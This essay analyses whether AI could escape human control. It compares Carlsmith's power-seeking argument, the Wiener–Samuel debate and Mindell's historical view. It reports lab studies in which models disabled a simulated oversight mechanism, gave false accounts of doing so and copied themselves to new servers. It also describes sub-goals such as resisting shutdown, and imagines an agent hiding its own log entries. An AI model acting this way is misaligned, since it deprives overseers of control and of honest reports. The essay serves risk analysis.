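Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about systems that people never meant to release from human control. He considers AI with three properties, none of which he calls autonomy. It has advanced capability, meaning it beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. It also has strategic awareness, meaning it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or if someone tried to turn it off.

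His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
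5. The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six steps of his argument are true at about 5%, a figure he described as highly unstable. He raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The total can be low even if each step is likely, since six steps with a 60% chance each would give slightly less than 5%.

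The fourth premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong objective will tend to seek power. Carlsmith contrasts two faults in an AI that runs an electricity grid. If its objectives lead it to supply only one of two towns during a storm, it does harm, but engineers can step in. If it also hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists the engineers who come to disconnect it, it is seeking power.

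In this argument, people approve a useful system for particular jobs after it behaves well in tests, but no one ever approves full autonomy. The system may then meet a situation that the tests didn't cover, or it may have behaved well in order to be deployed. Carlsmith also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of a training environment before anyone has decided to use it. Suppose the invoice agent, still limited to 500 euros, opened a second bank account and deleted its own entries from the log. The owner could truthfully say that she had never given it permission to work without her.

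She had, however, given it access to the bank and the log. Taken autonomy starts from something people granted, even if only a place to run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues include this in their account of how people could lose control. The AI must have the necessary capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must put it where it has the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A company that limits an agent's authority therefore also reduces the risk of taken autonomy, though the limits have to hold against an agent that may be looking for ways around them.

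The evidence is better for capability than for propensity. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied itself, or what researchers had presented as itself, to new servers. Because "at all costs" comes close to asking for such behavior, these results are weaker evidence of what models would do unprompted.

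In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that AI could not yet work by itself for long enough to escape control. That is less reassuring now, because by November agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Better planning doesn't make AI inclined to escape control, but the argument now depends more on whether it has that inclination.

Carlsmith is concerned about AI systems that pass their tests. He accepts that people's unwillingness to use a disobedient system is an important constraint, and that an AI that ignored instructions or hacked its own reward system in the laboratory would be of little use. He compares the systems that pass to chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be smarter than people, and that design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic there would be enormous pressure to use the chimpanzees, then to use them for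 military strategy and business, and sooner or later they would get a chance to take the food for themselves. In this comparison, the chimpanzees' appetites are fixed and at odds with ours. Developers have much more influence over what an AI pursues, so the disagreement is largely about whether they can use that influence reliably enough, and whether tests would reveal that they had failed.

### Control that nobody decided to give up

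AI systems can also gain influence without anyone choosing the overall result. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out that AI systems would have no reason to scheme for influence if people gave it to them. As these systems become faster and cheaper than workers, firms and armies may have to use them widely and cut back on human checks, or lose to competitors that do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* calls this passive loss of control, as opposed to active loss, in which an AI circumvents or opposes oversight.

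Passive loss lies between granted and taken autonomy. Each firm grants its own agents a little more authority, but no firm or government decides that machines should run the economy. Carlsmith similarly says that people can introduce a single system through a series of small decisions that each give it slightly more influence.

People may also give up control on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the deliberate release of highly agentic AI as a possible cause of lost control. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest motives for such a release, including profit, malice and a wish to see superintelligent machines replace humanity.

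Definitions of "loss of control" differ over which of these cases they include. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes one from the Institute for Security and Technology, in which a system "diverges from authorised constraints" so far that its operator can neither prevent the harm nor restore a safe state. This fits taken autonomy well but leaves out passive loss, where the machines might do only what people have authorised. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it. For example, a faulty agent could scramble the invoice firm's records so that neither the owner nor the agent could work out whom to pay.

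The remedies also differ. An owner who fears granting an agent too much authority can keep the 500-euro limit. Under competitive pressure, keeping the limit may only drive customers to a less careful rival, so she would need rules that bind both firms. Neither measure deals with an agent that evades its limits. For that, developers need to find out what the agent is pursuing and contain it in case they are wrong.

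### Goals of its own

Much of the fear that machines will take autonomy seems to depend on their wanting something. On a web page called *Autonomy*, the roboticist Robin Murphy separates "computational" autonomy from "political" autonomy. Engineers use the word in the computational sense, to mean a machine's ability to perform a task independently, perhaps unsupervised and with some freedom to change how it does the task. The centrifugal governor, a spinning device that regulated steam engines without human intervention, had this kind of autonomy but could not refuse to do its task. Political autonomy is the "you're not the boss of me" kind, like that of Gort, the robot in the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*.

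Murphy argues that a robot wouldn't take over the world unless someone programmed it to. She writes that AI programs have had unintended consequences but never exceeded their bounds, and that "the bounds were just poorly stated". AI-risk writers could accept most of this and still be worried, because a machine can cause a disaster while staying within poorly stated bounds. This is one of their main concerns, and Norbert Wiener shared it in 1960.

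Murphy's argument also fits hand-written programs better than it fits trained models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The training examples had fitted both goals, collecting the coin and reaching that location, equally well, and the agent had learned the wrong one. Nobody had programmed that goal, and the agent hadn't defied anyone.

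Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether autonomy requires a machine to have its own goals. Michael Luck and colleagues, who study systems of interacting programs, reserved the word for agents that generate their own goals. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook, instead judge autonomy by how much an agent relies on what it has learned rather than on its designer's prior knowledge. Autonomy in this sense is a form of capability, and an invoice agent gains it by learning that a certain supplier always bills twice in December, even though its goal hasn't changed.

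Franklin and Graesser defined an autonomous agent as one that acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) points out that a thermostat meets this definition. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) reverses Luck's usage, so that merely autonomous systems pursue goals they are given and only true agents develop new ones.

A goal can be a machine's "own" because the machine came up with it, or because nobody else can now cancel it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses only the second sense, counting an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over it, wherever its goals came from. By this definition, an agent told to pay suppliers on time becomes autonomous if its owner closes the firm without shutting the agent down or leaving anyone in charge of it, even though she gave it all its goals. An agent that invents its own projects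 is not autonomous if its owner can still cancel them.

This is a good reason not to add self-made goals as a fourth sense of autonomy. Someone who knows what a machine can do, what it is allowed to do and who can stop it already knows how free it is now. The machine's goals help to predict how that freedom will change, so they are better treated as a possible cause of capability, authority and absence of oversight. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists five sub-goals that would help with almost any objective, and together these could affect all three.

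| Sub-goal | What could change |
|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Oversight falls if the machine prevents people from switching it off |
| Keeping its objectives as they are | Oversight falls if the machine resists correction |
| Improving its own thinking | Capability rises |
| Developing technology | Capability rises |
| Acquiring resources | Effective authority rises, because money and computers bring influence |

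Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that even harmless-looking goals set by people can lead to self-preservation and power-seeking, because a machine that someone has switched off can't finish its task. The machine doesn't need a lasting ambition, since, as Carlsmith notes, a system may plan towards an objective once it has a task and have no objectives between tasks. Political autonomy like Gort's would be sufficient for the danger, but the argument requires only a sub-goal that nobody asked for or noticed.

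If goals are the cause, one remedy is to build capable AI without them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", trained to explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, not to act on the world. It could help researchers, or check the actions that other agents propose and block the risky ones. Keeping goals out may be difficult, and much of the plan is about preventing them from emerging during training. Even if the plan worked, it would address only autonomy that an AI takes for itself. People could still give an AI without goals a great deal of effective authority by doing whatever its answers suggested.

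## Where do the two sides talk past each other, and what disagreement is left?

In 1960, the journal *Science* published both sides of an argument about whether machines could escape human control. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on the dangers of machines that learn, and *Science* printed a version of the lecture the following May. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, replied in September. They disagreed strongly, but they were mostly answering different questions.

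### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener rejected the belief, common at the time, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He also rejected the inference many people drew from it, that people can interfere with any machine whenever they like because they made it. Part of his evidence was Samuel's checkers program, which, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat Samuel.

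Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine that works much faster than people may finish a task long before anyone grasps what it is doing, so people can correct it in theory but not in practice. He compared people in this position to a driver who hits a wall before he can react to seeing it.

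The power to stop a machine is also of little use to someone who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand up because he can't feel his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. The owner could shut it down on any day, but unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

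Wiener also thought it was contradictory for slaveholders to want a slave who was both intelligent and obedient. A clever Greek slave must often have steered a duller Roman master, and so had much of the effective authority even though the master had all the formal authority.

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the best-known lines of Samuel's reply. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them using the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

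These lines are about where a machine's intentions come from, and Wiener could have accepted nearly all of them. Wiener's bottle factory has no will of its own, and its only aim is the one its owner gave it, to make as many bottles as possible. The owner still goes bankrupt.

Wiener didn't generally suspect machines of having a will. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener traced the danger to human stupidity built into machines and explicitly not to any independent will. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, he still dismissed a robot takeover as science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to robots. He said machines would not declare war "unless we create a setup by which they will", and that if people ended up less intelligent than their machines, it would be suicide, not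 assassination. So he worried about people handing over authority as well as losing oversight.

Wiener did, however, invite Samuel's reply. His lecture opened with the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take control of mankind, and warned that this was coming "nearer and nearer", which sounds like a warning about ambitious machines. Wiener and Samuel also contradicted each other on whether anything can come out of a machine that nobody put in, but they meant different things, and both were right about the checkers program. Samuel meant that a program's behaviour follows from its instructions and data, while Wiener meant that it can include tactics its programmer never foresaw.

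Samuel concedes more than he may have realised when he mentions subsidiary intentions. Suppose a programmer gives a machine a goal and some general rules for working out sub-goals, and the machine works out that it must stop people from switching it off. By Samuel's account, that sub-goal derives from the programmer's intentions, but the machine would still try to stop the programmer from switching it off.

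Samuel had a better argument, and it does bear on oversight. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports his view that people must understand how to make a machine intelligent before they can do it, and that their control over machines grows with this understanding. He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. But he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

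Today's language models are in one respect closer to Samuel's exception than to his checkers program, although they are not copies of the brain. Training adjusts billions of connections automatically, and developers can produce a very capable model without understanding how it does most of what it does. Samuel's argument depended on people understanding the machines they build, which is now much less true.

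Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he described Wiener's later fears as "an almost paranoid obsession" and largely unjustified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* also says that Wiener's prophecies did not come true, which is correct about machines ruling over people. But Wiener's more modest claim, that people could keep the right to intervene but no longer have time to use it, has come true in places, as Peter Singer's account of the C-RAM gun shows. According to *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), Stuart Russell has returned to Wiener's lecture to question the basic assumptions of AI research.

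### Mindell's reply to Singer, and the missing replies to Mindell

Singer had written that policymakers and "the technology itself" were both moving rapidly towards pushing people out of the loop. In a 2015 talk at Google, Mindell replied that there was no evidence of such a natural evolution, and good evidence that people were becoming more closely involved with their machines.

Singer makes a claim about authority and oversight, and he names two causes. Mindell denies that technology is one of them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks better machines must end human supervision, since even a gun that fires too fast for its operator to overrule is in service only because somebody bought it. But if generals decide to stop requiring approval, people will still be out of the loop, even though no natural process put them there.

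Mindell did discuss policy when an audience member asked what would prevent someone from adding a gun to his automated helicopter. He answered that American forces released weapons only with some kind of human approval. He guessed that this policy would become stronger, because military professionals who no longer flew the aircraft would want to keep the decision about whom to kill and when. So far the guess looks wrong, if Human Rights Watch is right that the Pentagon has dropped its requirement for human judgement.

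He also told the audience that people were much more likely to die because of a poorly designed robot than an evil one. Few AI-risk writers would need to disagree, since a machine that does terrible damage because somebody gave it the wrong goal is poorly designed.

In *Missing Engagement* (2015), written 75 days after Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves* came out, the economist Robin Hanson said that he had looked through dozens of reviews and found no thoughtful response from anyone who expected rapid automation. Hanson, himself a sceptic about rapid automation, offered three explanations. People who expected it might know that Mindell's arguments were solid and prefer to ignore them, or they might consider the past no guide to the future. He thought it more plausible that writers were marketing their opinions separately instead of debating, much as firms advertise their products without mentioning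 their competitors'.

Hanson may have overlooked a fourth explanation, that Mindell hadn't clearly contradicted them. The debate he had in mind was about how quickly automation would displace jobs. Mindell's history shows that the most advanced vehicles still have a driver or pilot somewhere in the network. Waymo relies on people too, but with one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars, it needs far fewer of them than ordinary taxis would. Someone who expected taxi drivers to lose their jobs could have accepted most of Mindell's history and seen little to answer. But Mindell also argues that automation usually changes people's work and often adds to it. That argument bears directly on jobs and deserved a reply.

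### Six inferences that change the subject

In several of these exchanges, someone uses evidence about one sense of autonomy to draw a conclusion about another. The same few inferences keep coming up, more often in conversation and headlines than in careful books.

| Inference | Change of sense | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| People set its goal, so people control it | From authority over the goal to oversight | People can see what it is doing and stop it in time |
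| People have always supervised it, so it cannot work alone | From oversight to capability | They supervised it only because it needed help |
| It can work alone, so people will let it | From capability to authority | Nobody has any other reason to refuse |
| A person has the final say, so a person decides | From formal to effective authority | The person has the time and knowledge to disagree |
| It acts without asking, so nobody can stop it | From authority to absence of oversight | Nobody is watching who could step in |
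| Nobody would permit that, so it will not happen | From authority to oversight | The machine keeps to its permissions, or someone stops it if it doesn't |

In 1960, Wiener argued against the inference that whoever sets a machine's goal also controls the machine. People are tempted to make this inference because it is often correct. Someone who sets a kitchen timer for ten minutes controls it because she is standing next to it and can turn it off. An army that buries a mine also decides the mine's purpose, but it then leaves and is no longer there to disarm it.

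Supervising something doesn't show that it is unable to work alone, because people supervise for different reasons. An instructor sits beside a learner driver because the learner needs help, but a bank audits even its best cashier every month, and nobody takes this as a sign that she can't count. When oceanographers track an expensive robot because they want to know where it is, they are acting more like the bank than the instructor.

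People who expect machines to take over tend to make the opposite mistake and assume that a system shown to work will be used. The Space Shuttle had an automatic landing system, but commanders usually took manual control before landing. Careful AI-risk writers address whether people will use a system as well as whether it works. Carlsmith, for example, makes people's incentives to use the systems he fears a separate step in his argument and gives it its own probability. Readers can then dispute his claim about incentives, which is more useful than disputing whether the machines are "really" autonomous.

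Headline writers often infer that nobody can stop a system because it acts without asking. Waymo's cars choose their manoeuvres without anyone's approval, but California took them off its freeways within a week of two bad incidents in November. Some legal rules rest on the belief that a person with the final say must be making the decision, and a nominal reviewer can satisfy them.

The objection "Nobody would permit that", whether about an army's drones or a company's payroll, doesn't rule out taken autonomy, which needs no permission. It also fails when many people each permit a little, because small permissions can add up. The owner of the invoice firm might never let her agent spend 50,000 euros in a night, yet let it make any number of payments of up to 500 euros, and a hundred of those could total 50,000 euros.

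Each of the six missing premises can be true, and an argument that states its premise may be a good one. But people then have to find evidence for that premise, and evidence that a system needed help is quite different from evidence that people supervised it.

### What happens when nobody may say "autonomy"

A method from the philosopher David Chalmers helps to separate arguments about facts from arguments about what "full autonomy" means. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), he calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what an expression means. His main example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and his friends argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in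 front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the friends see this, they have nothing left to argue about, unless they also disagree about a fact, such as whether the animal is a squirrel or a mouse.

The method is to ban the disputed word and ask both sides to say what they disagree about without it. Whatever they can still state is the real disagreement, now put more clearly, and if they can't find anything, the dispute was only about the word. An argument that came entirely from one side misusing "full autonomy" would still count as verbal, even if a standards body had fixed the term's meaning.

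Mindell's position, stated without the word "autonomy", is roughly that people choose what every useful machine is for, and that where lives are at stake, they have usually ended up making more of the decisions, or watching more closely, than the engineers first planned. He thinks they should continue to.

AI-risk writers roughly argue that machines will become able to do nearly everything people can do, and that people will let them decide more and more. People may then fail to notice a machine doing something terrible, or be unable to stop it, especially if it tries to prevent them.

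Much of the disagreement then disappears. AI-risk writers don't deny that people choose what machines are for, and Mindell doesn't deny that machines can kill. Mindell calls full autonomy a myth, while Mitchell and colleagues call it a danger, but they give engineers much the same advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend agents that leave people some control, and Mindell recommends machines whose operators can turn the automation up or down. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, writes that if a dispute really is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over, and Mindell could do so with Mitchell and colleagues on this point.

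But Chalmers also observes that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between two people and a real one between two others. Mindell has little real disagreement with Mitchell and colleagues over "full autonomy is a myth", but a good deal with Carlsmith. Carlsmith described the systems he feared by their abilities and plans, so his argument doesn't depend on the word "autonomy". He and Mindell would still disagree about how much we can learn about future machines from past ones, whether people will still have their reasons for holding machines back, and whether a right to intervene will remain meaningful.

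### Are supervised machines a guide to general ones?

The historians argue that the past is the only evidence anyone has, and that it already includes enormous improvements in machines. Mindell told his audience at Google that someone in 1960 who heard about a computer with a 10-megahertz clock and three megabytes of memory would have thought it plenty for fully autonomous ships. Engineers got that computer and far better ones, and people were still intervening in all these systems. Anyone who says the next improvement will end that intervention therefore has to explain why the earlier ones didn't. A general-purpose machine also operates in a wider range of situations than a specialised one, so it can surprise its owners in more ways, which gives them more reason to watch it.

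AI-risk writers can reply that none of the machines in this history could make plans about the people supervising it, copy itself to another computer, or persuade an engineer to leave it running. James Kinsey's underwater robot confused the people on the ship when it wandered off to the southwest, but it was not aware of them. A machine that can tell when people are watching might behave well only then, so its good record would be weaker evidence of how it behaves unwatched than the same record from a robot that can't tell.

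If the danger depends on abilities that machines lacked until recently, many uneventful decades are weak evidence against it. Samuel's 1981 verdict has this weakness, because few machines of the previous two decades had much ability to learn.

This reply weakens the historians' argument about machines more than their argument about people. Owners want to know where an expensive machine is, whether or not it is specialised. But the historical record can't show how a machine that understands its own supervision will respond to it. The models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism in the laboratory offer only a hint. Better evidence would come from general-purpose agents doing ordinary work while people interrupt them and change their instructions at times the agents can't predict.

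### Will people still have reasons to hold machines back?

In Mindell's cases, the people who wanted a say usually had the power to insist on one. Astronauts could influence the design of their spacecraft, and the Navy listened when its helicopter frightened the Marines. The machines were also expensive, so their owners had a strong reason to look after them. Whether such pressures will apply to cheap office software depends on institutions and money, and people disagreed about that long before the software existed.

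Burck described a warning by David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. They feared that people would let computers settle moral and social questions because the answers came out so neatly, and that military computers would react before the people nominally in charge had time to judge. Burck considered the warning one-sided. He argued that nothing would make an American company more vulnerable to smart competitors than handing its responsibilities to a machine. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues instead expect competition to put companies at a disadvantage if they keep checking their machines' work.

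Either could be right, depending on what checking costs and who pays for mistakes. Suppose a firm's agent gets a payment wrong with probability *p*, each mistake does damage *D*, and the firm itself bears a share *s* of that damage. If a check costs *c* and always catches the mistake, checking saves the firm money when

*s* × *p* × *D* > *c*

Say that a check costs 2 euros.

| Situation | *s* | *p* | *D* | What a check saves the firm | Does it pay to check? |
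|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original invoice agent | 1 | 3% | €200 | €6 | Yes |
| The improved agent | 1 | 0.1% | €200 | €0.20 | No |
| The same error rate, where a mistake is a disaster | 1 | 0.1% | €1,000,000 | €1,000 | Yes |
| The same disaster, with nearly all the damage to other people | 0.001 | 0.1% | €1,000,000 | €1 | No |

Burck is right about the original agent, since a firm that stopped checking it would lose money to a more careful rival. With the improved agent, the careful firm loses money to the one that stopped checking, though this may not matter much because the agent's mistakes are small as well as rare. Mindell's history mostly concerns disasters that would hit the people making the decision, such as the astronauts inside the lander. The AI-risk writers worry most about the last row, where the damage is as great as in the row above but hardly any of it falls on whoever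 decides whether to check.

The historians' best answer is that law and regulation can change *s*. If courts make firms pay for the harm they cause to strangers, the last row becomes the same as the row above it. California's quick action against Waymo also shows that a government can hold back a machine whose owner would prefer to keep running it.

That answer is good for machines whose failures are visible and limited. Everyone could see Waymo's cars in the construction zone, and nobody had to guess how likely they were to drive into one. The answer is weaker where a firm couldn't pay for the damage, where rival countries each fear that the other will stop checking first, or where nobody knows *p*. It also depends on somebody being able to act after the first serious failure, but Carlsmith's argument ends with a failure that people can't recover from.

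### Does a right to intervene stay effective?

Much of the AI-risk writers' evidence on ineffective control comes from human-machine researchers such as Bainbridge and Parasuraman. The two camps draw different lessons from this work. Mindell and his colleagues treat ineffective control mainly as a design flaw that can be fixed, while the AI-risk writers suspect that no design will make control of some machines effective.

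The case for better design is supported by successes such as the helicopter that gave a Marine a minute and a few simple commands. Mindell also said he found it hard to picture a fully autonomous car without a red stop button. He argued that designers who left it out would have to claim that they had understood driving completely in advance and that a person in the car could never have anything to add.

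Wiener's bottle factory shows the limit of this argument. Its owner had the equivalent of a stop button but didn't know he should press it. A passenger may well know when to press one while awake, but will not while asleep.

Another questioner, who could no longer drive a manual car after two years in the United States, worried that people would forget basic skills. Mindell replied that automatic cars still have low gears, which drivers can select when they have a reason to. This shows that drivers keep the authority to change gear, but it doesn't address the worry about ability, because a driver may have forgotten when a low gear would help.

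The AI-risk writers' best argument is that the gap between machine and overseer could grow until no display or training can close it. Wiener thought people might always be able to understand a machine eventually, but saw no guarantee that they would do so before it had finished its task, or even within a given number of generations. People also have less incentive to check a machine the better it gets, as Aghion and Tirole's busy principal illustrates. And a machine might try to hide what it is doing, which a bottle factory does not.

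Some answers, however, such as a supplier's account number, remain easy to check no matter how capable the machine is. Other machines can help with checking, but someone then has to decide how far to trust them.

Experiments could test part of this disagreement. A company could plant known mistakes in an agent's work, measure what share its reviewers catch in time, and repeat the test with each new model. If that share held steady as the agents improved, it would support the historians' faith in design, but if it kept falling despite better tools and training, it would support Wiener. The test would be less informative about deliberate concealment, because an agent might conceal things more cleverly than the people who planted the mistakes.

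### Do the two sides simply want different things?

Someone might object that the historians and the AI-risk writers disagree because they care about different things, not because of facts or definitions. Mindell clearly values people's control over their own machines. On a drive to the grocery store, he says, somebody has to choose between speed, fuel efficiency and safety when they conflict, and "it might as well be you". He would have a reason to object to a car that chose for its passengers, even if it chose perfectly. AI-risk writers put much more weight on avoiding the worst outcome. Even if both sides agreed that badly designed robots will cause many more deaths this decade than rebellious ones, and that the chance of a later catastrophe is 10%, they could still disagree about which problem deserves attention first.

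The term "full autonomy" is also harder to give up because it carries a value judgment. Chalmers warns that some words, such as "torture" and "terrorism", carry such strong approval or condemnation that it matters a great deal what people apply them to. Even if philosophers distinguish several senses of "torture", a government that avoids the word will face less criticism. Similarly, people who hear that full autonomy is a myth may stop worrying about weapons that already choose their own targets, and a newspaper can make an ordinary drone sound sinister by calling it fully autonomous.

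The parties to a contract may also have to agree on what a word covers before they can tell whether anyone has broken the contract. If Anthropic and the Pentagon had signed an agreement that ruled out "fully autonomous weapons", they couldn't have settled a dispute about a supervised gun by avoiding the phrase.

The objection is correct that the two sides would still have different values if they agreed on all the facts. But values don't explain the whole dispute. If they did, new evidence shouldn't change anyone's forecast, yet Carlsmith doubled his estimate within about a year, and Mindell says the next decades could prove him wrong. Their advice would probably also differ more than it does. Both want people to be able to step in, whether to protect a pilot's judgement or to prevent a disaster.

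Values may still influence which forecasts people find easy to believe. A pilot who loves flying has a reason to hope aircraft will always need pilots, and someone who has spent years studying catastrophes may be quick to see signs of one. These possible influences are a reason to check their evidence carefully, but they don't show that either person is wrong.

Some conflicts are only about values. After Mindell argued for the red stop button, an audience member liked the idea but wanted the button in "everybody else's car". It would protect that person from reckless drivers, but it would also let any stranger on the road stop Mindell's car. Better crash statistics could show how many lives such a button would save, but not how much control over their own cars drivers should give up in exchange.
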